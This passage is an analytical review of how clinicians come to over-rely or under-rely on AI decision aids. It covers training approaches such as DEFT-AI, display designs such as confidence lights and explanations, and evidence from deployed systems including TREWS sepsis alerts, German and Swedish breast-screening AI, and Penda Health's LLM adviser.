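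*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments support this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some trained students still followed wrong diagnoses. But a fall in overlooked faults from 80% to 18% is a large benefit, even if it applies only to the kind of failure people have practised.

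### Teaching during ordinary clinical work

Supervisors can also use real patients to teach. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* review, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) propose a framework for doctors who supervise students and junior colleagues. Besides wrong advice, they worry that a trainee who leaves her reasoning to an LLM may lose skills, never develop them, or learn the LLM's mistakes. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed an LLM's errors in clinical scenarios.

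The framework is called DEFT-AI, for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for medical teachers, explains the steps. Suppose a junior doctor says that a patient's breathlessness is caused by heart failure, and that a chatbot agrees. Her supervisor would:

- ask for her own reasoning and what she typed into the chatbot (diagnosis);
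- ask what supports heart failure, what counts against it and whether she read the chatbot's sources (evidence);
- ask where her reasoning differed from the chatbot's and which of them was right (feedback);
- teach whatever she was missing about breathlessness or about chatbots (teaching);
- advise her on how to use AI for such cases in future (AI recommendation).

The evidence step resembles the deliberate reflection that Hanhart and Zohar single out as effective. The framework also accounts for under-reliance. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the review, describes ignoring correct AI advice as a lost benefit.

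According to Medical Brief, Abdulnour and colleagues developed DEFT-AI from more than 70 earlier publications on education, cognitive science and how people work with AI. They did not test it. Professional bodies and universities have adopted it. The American Academy of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology (AAAAI, 2026) recommends it to supervisors in a handout, and UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* introduces it as a way to prevent the loss of skills. This adoption shows that teachers find it useful, but not that it improves trainees' decisions.

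DEFT-AI costs little and needs no special software, but it has two weaknesses as a way to teach trainees when to rely on a system. Supervisors can only discuss the cases that come up, so if the chatbot is usually right, a trainee may go months without seeing an instructive failure. Trainees who consult the chatbot before thinking about the patient may also be unable to separate their own reasoning from its answer. Supervisors could reduce this second problem by asking trainees to write down a diagnosis before they consult the chatbot.

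Coaching can also continue after clinicians start using a system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, introduced AI Consult, an LLM tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. Colleagues who were good at using the tool explained its strengths and limitations to others and gave them weekly feedback. Clinicians then left fewer of its most serious warnings unresolved, but Penda had also changed the way they worked, so the coaching may not have caused the improvement. Acting on more warnings also doesn't show that clinicians could tell correct warnings from false ones. If coaches praise people only for acting on warnings, they may encourage over-reliance.

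### A training set for an image reader

These results suggest how a hospital could train radiologists to use a tool that looks for lung nodules on chest X-rays. In an invented example, the tool finds 95% of nodules and wrongly marks 4% of films without one. The department reads 100,000 films a year, of which 1,000 show a nodule, so the tool misses 50. It misses 32 of the 100 nodules behind the heart and 18 of the other 900. One radiologist would see too few of these misses to learn from them, but the whole department would have enough for a lesson if later scans had revealed them.

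The trainer also finds that many false marks are healed rib fractures, and that the tool is good at finding small nodules in clear parts of the lung that radiologists often overlook. The first part of the training could use 20 films:

| Film | Number | Tool's result |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule behind the heart, not marked | 5 | Wrong |
| Nodule behind the heart, marked | 5 | Right |
| Healed rib fracture, marked as a nodule | 3 | Wrong |
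| Nodule over a rib, marked | 3 | Right |
| Small nodule that radiologists often overlook, marked | 4 | Right |

The set includes both missed nodules and false marks because practice with one kind of failure may not help with the other. It also includes similar films on which the tool is right, so that radiologists don't conclude that it always fails behind the heart. From the last row, they learn when to accept its advice. Five examples of a pattern are meant to show that misses behind the heart can look different, but the number is a guess. No experiment has established that five is better than two or ten.

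The radiologist reads each film, records her answer, sees the tool's result and gives a final answer. She then learns from the patient's later CT scan whether she and the tool were right. The feedback should also state the pattern, the tool's accuracy for it and what she should do. For example, it might read, "The tool misses 32% of nodules behind the heart and 2% elsewhere. Search behind the heart yourself, even when the tool marks nothing." She then practises the kinds of case she got wrong, preferably on new films so that she can't just remember the answer.

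The trainer knows the correct answer for every film, whatever the radiologist decides, so the radiologist can learn from the trainer's feedback what the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments failed to learn from their patients.

The tool is wrong on 8 of the 20 training films, or 40%, but on only about 4% of films in practice, so the training may teach radiologists to trust it too little. Suppose a radiologist working alone is right on 90% of films and her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. In 1,000 ordinary films, only the tool would be right on 96 and only she would be right on 36. When they disagree and she has no other clue, the tool therefore has a 73% chance of being right. If the training led her to believe that it is wrong 40% of the time, she would expect it to be right in only 14% of disagreements. She would then keep her own answer every time and get 900 films right,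 when always following the tool would give her 960.

Telling her the true error rate would help, but she should also experience it. The second part of the training could use 100 films, 20 with a nodule and 80 without. At its usual accuracy, the tool would miss one nodule and wrongly mark about three of the films without one, so it would be wrong on about 4% of the films. Nodules are still far more common in this set than in practice, and the trainer should say so. At a minute per film, both parts together would take about two hours.

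Radiologists should then take a test on new films, with their first answers recorded. Four or five wrong results per person are too few to judge an individual, but the department could pool everyone's answers to see whether both RAIR and RSR improved.

### Forgetting and updates

The effects of one session like this may not last for years. Mozannar and colleagues tested people immediately after training, and the Berlin students' longest sessions lasted about two hours. Radiologists would work with the tool for months between failures they noticed, and its many correct results would give them reasons to relax. A department could retest a few of its radiologists after three and six months to decide when to repeat the training.

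An update to the AI can make even well-remembered lessons wrong. Mozannar and colleagues recognised this in 2021, but they kept the AI fixed in their experiments.

Suppose an update reduces the tool's misses from 50 to 36 in every 1,000 nodules. It now misses only 5 of the 100 nodules behind the heart, but 15 of the 100 near the collarbones, where it used to do well, and 16 of the other 800. Suppose too that trained radiologists catch 80% of the tool's misses where they search carefully and 20% elsewhere.

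| Out of 1,000 nodules | Missed by the tool | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, radiologists search behind the heart | 50 | 21 |
| New version, radiologists still search behind the heart | 36 | 26 |
| New version, radiologists also search near the collarbones | 36 | 17 |

The new version is more accurate, but patients are worse off until the radiologists learn which kinds of cases it now misses. Telling them, correctly, that the tool has improved could make things worse if it led them to check its results less.

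The hospital could avoid this by running its stored films through the new version before the switch and comparing the results with the old ones. Radiologists would need new lessons only on the patterns found in films where the two versions differ. The supplier of a general-purpose LLM may change it without much notice, so a hospital could keep a fixed set of written cases and rerun them regularly, several times each, to check whether its lessons about the LLM are still true.

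## Experiments that change the display or the order of work

Clinicians forget training, and what they remember can become wrong when the AI is updated. A hospital could reduce both problems by showing the training information on the screen and updating it whenever the system changes. It could also change the order of work, so that clinicians form their own view of a patient before they see the AI's advice. Neither change is certain to help. In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, people who saw rules about the AI's weaknesses as they worked did no better than people who didn't.

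### A traffic light for each recommendation

The Lahore team's third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, tested a display of this kind. In the team's second trial, planted errors had lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points. In the third, 72 trained physicians judged six vignettes and could look at a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

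One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test cases and a traffic light for each recommendation. The light's colour depended on the average of three LLMs' confidence ratings for that recommendation (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test cases, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

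Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three flawed vignettes, scores on those rose by about 15 points. Unlike the first two Lahore trials, this one randomly assigned a remedy, so it is evidence that a display can help physicians who have already taken a course.

The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the light helped, because the same physicians saw both. If the figure was 90%, for example, it would have been far too high for this trial, where only half of ChatGPT's recommendations were right, and it might have made physicians more trusting. The light would then have provided all the benefit and also offset some harm from the figure. Alternatively, the figure may have reminded physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes, so that they checked everything more carefully and hardly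 needed the light. Two more groups, one with only the figure and one with only the light, would have settled this. The answer matters to a hospital because it can display a benchmark figure at almost no cost, while the light needs three more LLMs to check every recommendation.

The light's reliability also depends on how many errors the models behind it miss, and whether they miss the same ones. Suppose each of the three misses 20% of ChatGPT's errors. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss only 8 of every 1,000 errors. If they miss the same ones, perhaps because they learned from similar text, all three will miss 200. They might then all rate a wrong recommendation at 95%, and the physician would see the same orange light as for a correct recommendation with that rating.

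One of the three checking models, GPT-5.1, was also the model whose advice they were checking. This may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers wrote the errors and the flawed text therefore differed from GPT-5.1's own answer. In a hospital, GPT-5.1 would be checking its own mistakes, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could easily lead it to rate that diagnosis highly. The trial probably overstates how useful the light would be in practice.

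False alarms would also be more common in practice. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong, about nine in ten red lights would be correct. If only 5% were wrong, 1,000 recommendations would produce 40 correct red lights and 95 false ones, and physicians might soon learn to ignore red lights.

### Accuracy on similar cases

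Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, propose showing a different figure, the AI's accuracy on past cases similar to the current one. They report that, in an experiment with 272 people and five conditions, stating this figure improved decisions but stating the AI's overall accuracy did not.

Their article is about physicians, but the participants were not. The experiment appears to be the one that Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Predictions*. They recruited American adults online to judge, from details such as job and education, whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a random forest, a fairly simple kind of model, and was right 80% of the time. Participants did 10 practice cases and then 40 for a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

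Behzad and colleagues estimated accuracy on similar cases by training a second model to predict the AI's errors. This model grouped people by their characteristics, and the display showed how often the AI had been right for the relevant group. The same method could show a radiologist that her tool misses 32% of nodules on films like the one she is reading, so she wouldn't have to remember the figure from a training session.

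| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Showing an ordinary confidence score worked at least as well as showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases, which Gurney and colleagues do not mention in their abstract. The gain from the similar-cases figure is also uncertain. It was statistically significant compared with people who had no AI, but Behzad and colleagues recruited that group separately, so this comparison was not randomised. The gain over showing the prediction alone was 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

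We learn more from looking at when people followed the AI. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the confidence score and the similar-cases figure were both low, as they should be, for half of the AI's mistakes and misleadingly high for the other half. The next table shows how each display changed the odds of following the AI, compared with showing only its prediction. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, and a value below 1 means people followed the AI less.

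| | Overall accuracy | Confidence score | Accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| AI wrong, figure low | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AI wrong, figure misleadingly high | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Showing people overall accuracy made them follow right and wrong advice more by about the same amount, although the increases for wrong advice could be due to chance. The other two figures helped people tell right advice from wrong, but only when the figures were accurate. When they were misleadingly high, people followed wrong advice more than if they had seen no figure.

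Gurney and colleagues write that the similar-cases figure was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In their results, it was only less harmful than a confidence score in those cases, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also suggest that people learn to calibrate their reliance through exposure, not explanation, because participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI better. But every group had the same exposure, including those that hardly improved.

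People tend to believe a figure about the case at hand, so a hospital should find out how often the figure is misleading before showing it to anyone. Hanhart and Zohar's warning applies here because a confidence score is least dependable for patients unlike those in the training data. A figure based on similar past cases is also less dependable when the hospital has few of them.

Describing an AI's behavior in words can also help people see where it is strong. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told participants how an AI behaved on particular kinds of cases, and accuracy rose in two of three tasks. Much of the gain came from people relying on the AI more where it was accurate. People correcting the AI's failures contributed less than the researchers had expected.

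Some evidence from medicine suggests that low confidence scores affect people more than high ones. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, a low confidence score reduced participants' stated trust, while a high one made no significant difference. Participants also reported more stress when the system added a tumour's location and probability estimates.

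### Giving clinicians the AI's reasons

A display can also explain why the AI reached its answer, so that clinicians can judge its reasons. In an early test of this in medicine, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure, sometimes with advice from a deliberately biased AI. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and pictures showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce the harm. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concluded more generally that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

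Newer systems can explain themselves in fluent prose. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Each judged 12 cases, and the AI was right in about 79% of them. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of four displays:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence;
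- a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI;
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis;
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, an old OpenAI model.

Physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction without an explanation helped most and the written explanation helped least (17.7 points), but the difference between them could be due to chance. However, physicians who saw the written explanation were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those without AI showed almost no such pattern. This difference in confidence could help a doctor decide when to ask a dermatologist, even if her own diagnosis is no better.

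Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice with all four displays. The task was a fair test of whether physicians accept help, but it was a poor test of whether they resist wrong advice, because they had few correct answers for that advice to change. The AI was wrong in two or three cases per physician, and at 11.5% accuracy, a physician would have answered only about 0.3 of those cases correctly without the AI.

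The effect of wrong advice is much clearer in the other half of the study, in which 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Predictions with written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong. Predictions alone raised it by 8.6 and lowered it by 14.6. The explanations mostly made people more likely to follow the AI. On these figures, adding explanations improves average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. It was right in 10 cases out of 12, so people did better on average with explanations, even though more of them were misled when it was wrong.

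Explanations can raise professionals' trust in an AI above their confidence in their own work. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their trust averaged 7.3 for an AI without explanations and 8.8 for one with them, while their confidence in their own marking was 8.4. The researchers concluded that one participant, who performed poorly, had misplaced trust in the system.

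In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a more interactive system, AICare. It predicts the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early. It shows how the risk has changed over time and which test results matter most, and a DeepSeek LLM writes a summary. Sixteen clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics each assessed five patients with AICare and five without.

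The clinicians were significantly more confident with AICare and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight of them, who were right in 29 of 40 judgements (72.5%) with AICare and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it. A difference of four could easily be chance. The study was too small to detect even a large improvement, so it does not show that AICare raised confidence without raising accuracy. But a hospital that had only the confidence ratings would think AICare had been shown to work.

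Senior clinicians using AICare inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors. Seniors' accuracy rose from 56% to 80%, while juniors' fell from 73% to 60%. These results fit the idea that explanations help people who use them to check the AI, but there were only three juniors, and neither change was statistically significant.

Whether a clinician can check an explanation probably matters more than how detailed it is. In Yan and colleagues' example, the AI advised against adenosine because the patient had asthma, and a doctor can check that reason against a guideline within a minute. A heat map shows where the AI found its evidence but gives the doctor little to look up.

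### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of these designs in an online experiment with members of the public, who had to give their own answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but people liked them less.

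Many experiments ask clinicians for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, but few test whether answering first helps. For example, in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), 50 American physicians proposed how to treat a patient with chest pain and then saw AI advice. No group saw the advice first, so the study can't show whether the order mattered.

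Xu and colleagues tested the order of work. Some physicians diagnosed each skin condition alone and then saw the AI's advice. Others saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, with an estimated difference of 2 percentage points. The uncertainty range ran from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

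The order seemed to matter more for deference. Xu and colleagues called a physician deferential if she was right only in cases where the AI was right. Seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential physicians, and the increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, with written explanations. The measure is crude, because a physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right in each case would still count as deferential about three times in four. She would probably get all of the AI's two or three errors wrong by herself. This problem affects both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it means the label often reflects skill more than deference.

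HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which covers the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, says the findings suggest that users should commit to a first hypothesis before seeing the AI's output. This is a reasonable precaution against anchoring, but final accuracy was equal, so hospitals have little reason to expect it to improve diagnoses.

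Deciding first could also increase under-reliance. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists who rated each lesion before seeing the AI's rating corrected only 10% of the mistakes that the AI could have fixed. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's rating first, so it doesn't show whether committing to an answer made the dermatologists less willing to change it.

The extra time is easier to estimate. A radiologist who takes 20 seconds to record a first answer and reads 100 films a day will spend 33 minutes a day recording answers. She also has to read each film in full before seeing the tool's marks, which removes much of the time the tool could have saved. But a written first answer also lets the hospital calculate RAIR and RSR, and it could matter in court, since a study with mock jurors suggests that reading order may influence jurors.

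A department could save time by requiring a first answer only for the kinds of film on which the tool often fails. If that applied to 15 films a day, the radiologist would spend five minutes recording answers. The department would have to know which kinds of film those are, and radiologists would still be exposed to any the department had not found.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ask whether people should see every case. In their online fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own judgement and partly because they underestimated the AI. If clinicians are similar, telling them more about the AI's accuracy would not address the main cause of their under-reliance. The best policy in the experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give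 people the uncertain ones with its prediction.

For a hospital, this would save a lot of time and concentrate clinicians' attention where the AI is unsure. But it would also remove the last check on mistakes the AI makes confidently, which in medicine may affect a whole group of patients. The loss depends on how carefully clinicians check those cases now, and the drop in effort suggests that some of that checking adds little.

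### How the effects compare with training

The results of display changes and training look comparable until one considers what the researchers measured.

| Change | Participants | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy and traffic light (third Lahore trial) | Trained physicians | Diagnostic reasoning score, half of the advice wrong | 7.6 points higher |
| Accuracy on similar cases (Behzad and colleagues) | American adults online | Right answers about incomes | 2.5 points higher than with the prediction alone; could be chance |
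| Lessons about where the AI fails (Mozannar and colleagues) | Adults online | Right answers about traffic lights | 5.4 points higher |
| Practice with missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | Engineering students | Share who overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% instead of 80% |

The 7.6-point gain in Lahore can't show that a traffic light works better than lessons, because the Lahore score included marks for listing evidence and next steps, while Mozannar and colleagues counted right answers. Half of the advice in Lahore was also wrong, which left much more room for improvement. If the display added 15 points on flawed recommendations and nothing on the others, it would add less than one point overall when 5% of recommendations are wrong. The Berlin result is larger still, but it covers a single failure and does not measure how often students rejected right diagnoses.

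Results in the wider literature are also mixed. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. They call for common measures so that results can be compared across experiments.

Researchers could compare training with a better display by randomly assigning clinicians to one, the other, both or neither, and measuring RAIR, RSR and accuracy on the same cases. The third Lahore trial included only the groups with training alone and with both, since all its physicians had taken a course. It shows that a better display can help trained physicians, but not whether untrained physicians would have gained as much from it.

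## What deployed systems show

Hospital software can record when an alert fired, whether anyone opened it, whether the clinician followed or overrode it, how long the response took, and what happened to the patient. Unlike most experiments, these records cover real patients, ordinary interruptions and the system's own mistakes.

Records from deployed systems usually don't show what the clinician thought before seeing the system's advice, or provide a prompt way to tell whether that advice was correct. If a doctor orders antibiotics ten minutes after a sepsis alert, the log doesn't show whether she ordered them because of the alert. If the patient then recovers quickly, the alert may look false even if it was correct. A high override rate could therefore mean that clinicians ignore good advice or that they sensibly reject bad advice.

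### The TREWS sepsis alert

Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning to estimate whether a patient is developing sepsis from her medical record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how a 285-bed hospital introduced it. The team first explained to staff how they had built and tested the alert, and found clinicians willing to champion it. TREWS went live in the emergency department in November 2017 and, after some refinements, in the rest of the hospital in March 2018. Doctors wanted to check alerts at the bedside, so TREWS issued one only after the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction.

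TREWS, a sepsis alert system, screened 469,419 visits to five hospitals over two years and issued 31,591 alerts. A doctor who opens an alert can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours. According to Henry and colleagues, users of most such systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital has dedicated staff for this.

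The 89% evaluation rate measures attention, not agreement, because dismissing an alert counts as evaluating it. Clinicians confirmed sepsis for only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. A later classification of the patients gives a rough idea of whether clinicians confirmed the right ones. They had confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts for patients classified as having sepsis and, by subtraction, about 25% of those for patients classified as not having it.

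That gap probably overstates how well doctors can tell right alerts from wrong ones. The classification relied partly on orders that suggest a doctor suspected infection. A doctor who confirms an alert is likely to place such orders, which makes the patient more likely to be counted as having had sepsis. Some doctors had probably also noticed the sepsis before the alert.

Clinicians dismissed correct alerts more often in the evening and at night, and when the patient lacked typical symptoms. The second pattern is more worrying because doctors most need the alert for those patients.

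Adams and colleagues (2022) found that, among patients with sepsis whose TREWS alert came before any antibiotics, adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Nobody assigned patients to a prompt or a slow response, so *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, is wrong to call the study a trial that showed reduced mortality. Doctors confirm an alert fastest when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and those patients would probably have received antibiotics sooner even without TREWS. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they could not adjust for what the doctor already suspected, because TREWS did not record it.

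### How users came to trust TREWS

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at the first hospital between October 2018 and April 2019, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. None fully understood how it worked, and some wrongly believed it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the previous alert had. They did not think understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions.

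Clinicians who used TREWS had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patient, hearing colleagues recommend it, and learning how its developers had tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled his own. Being able to question the developers and ask for changes also helped. The clinicians described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" and saw the diagnosis as theirs. Henry and colleagues call this human-machine teaming, which means dividing a task so that people and a system each cover some of the other's errors.

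These are sensible reasons to trust a system, but the interviews don't show that the resulting trust was well calibrated. In Vinas and colleagues' study, physicians also saw how an AI's advice turned out over 60 patients and still believed useless labels. The interviews took place at one hospital with people who had kept using TREWS, and some of the researchers had a financial interest in the system.

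Clinicians suggested that trial evidence, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed an alert, would persuade them to act on alerts before symptoms appeared. A hospital could provide the second kind of evidence by sending doctors the outcomes of alerts they had dismissed, much like the after-action reviews that Hawley wanted for Patriot crews. It should also send them the false alerts they had confirmed, or they would only learn to trust the system more.

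### Other sepsis alerts

Clinicians' responses to the Epic Sepsis Model have varied widely. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. It also reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but 63% of the time using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

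The model seems to have learned partly from signs that doctors were already worried. If so, an alert gives a doctor little new information, and she may wrongly take it as independent confirmation of her suspicion. Ignoring most of the alerts may then have been closer to appropriate reliance than the 13% suggests. TREWS may share this problem to some extent, since it alerts only after signs appear that a doctor can see.

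At Duke University's hospital, nurses watch scores from a system called Sepsis Watch and pass their assessment to emergency physicians. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, an interview study from 2020, found that this arrangement worked well. Having nurses review the scores spares physicians most false alarms, but the physicians' response then reflects their trust in the nurse as well as in the system.

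A randomised trial in Thailand provides better evidence that alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. Random assignment removes the problem of obvious cases getting the fastest responses. But these figures cover only patients with sepsis, so they don't show how many patients without it also received antibiotics. Only 3 of the 11 studies in the review measured care or patient outcomes after an alert went into use.

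### Breast screening in Germany

In breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram independently. The PRAIM study of AI in Germany's screening programme (Eisemann et al., *Nature Medicine*, January 2025) covered 463,094 women whom 119 radiologists screened between July 2021 and February 2023. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed.

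The AI, Vara MG, tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it had a "safety net", an alarm that appeared only if the radiologist had already called the examination normal. The records therefore contain the radiologist's first opinion for the cases where she and the AI disagreed.

The safety net raised an alarm for 3,959 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alarms (27%) and rejected 2,882. The accepted alarms led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. No cancer was found in the women behind the other 873 accepted alarms.

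Nobody knows how many of the rejected alarms were right, but this hardly affects relative self-reliance (RSR). If none were right, radiologists kept their correct first answer in 2,882 of 3,755 cases, or 77%. If 200 were right, RSR would be 75%. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is much less certain. It would be 80% if 51 of the rejected alarms had flagged cancers, but only about 50% if 200 had. The second radiologist might still have caught some of those cancers.

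Accepting a false alarm also did little harm. It sent the examination to a meeting where radiologists discussed it, and about half of the accepted alarms went no further. Because missing a cancer is worse, radiologists could reasonably have accepted more alarms than they did.

The AI also tagged 154,881 examinations as normal, but at least one radiologist found 8,032 of them (5%) suspicious. These led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. If radiologists had followed every tag, they would have spared 1,885 women an unnecessary recall but missed the 20 cancers. Radiologists did not treat the tag as final, though they may still have read tagged examinations less carefully. To check this, researchers would need to count the cancers found later in women with tagged examinations, and the 2025 paper did not have that information.

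### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial has data on later cancers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 to standard double reading or to reading with the AI system Transpara. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score. Two radiologists read the highest-risk examinations and one read the rest.

Sánchez summarises three analyses of the trial, the latest from 2026:

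| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. If radiologists had begun to approve whatever the AI left unmarked, more cancers should have appeared between screenings. The trial found slightly fewer, though the difference could be due to chance. Specificity did not change, so radiologists also can't have accepted many extra false marks.

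This result is compatible with the British experiment, in which readers' sensitivity on cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers. On the British figures, readers would find about seven of those ten without the AI and four with it, a loss of three. If the AI helps them find ten more among the other 90, they still find seven more cancers overall.

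MASAI shows that screening with this AI was safe by the measures it used, which is what a health service most needs to know. It doesn't show how often individual radiologists overlooked a cancer because the AI had not marked it. Such errors matter more when only one radiologist reads the examination, since no colleague will correct them. Researchers could look for them by asking radiologists who don't know the AI's result to reread the original images from patients whose cancers surfaced between screenings.

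### An LLM adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, treat most patients. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), one officer credits Penda's LLM tool, AI Consult, with prompting her to refer a child who she said would otherwise have gone home. A specialist then confirmed the child's condition.

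In the first version, from 2024, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The LLM made actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these (58%) appeared in the final notes. These figures suggest that clinicians ignored much good advice and adopted much of the harmful advice, though some unchanged notes may already have been right, and some harmful recommendations may have matched what the clinician already planned to do. At least 101 of the 115 harmful cases also counted as matching guidelines, so a clinician who checked the advice against a guideline could still have missed the harm.

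The second version, from January 2025, uses GPT-4o to check notes as clinicians write them. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice they can choose to open, and red for a serious concern they must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* followed 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians and ran it in the background for the others without showing them its warnings, so the records show how often a warning would have cleared without the clinician seeing it.

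Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place. In the first weeks it was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians had the tool, so showing the warnings had made almost no difference. Penda then made the tool faster, asked clinicians to write their notes while the patient was still there, discussed successful cases in training sessions, and told each clinician how her rate compared with her colleagues'. The share fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others.

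The share of visits that started with a red warning also fell, from 45% to 35%, among clinicians with the tool. The researchers take this as a sign that the tool taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned what to record to avoid a warning, such as a patient's temperature, whether or not recording it improves care.

Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by physicians who reviewed the visit notes without knowing which clinicians had it. But the physicians were judging notes, and two who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than chance. They also found no serious diagnostic error in 54% of visits where the diagnosis was still marked red at the end, so a clinician who cleared every warning would sometimes have changed a sound diagnosis. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study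 and took part in the analysis.

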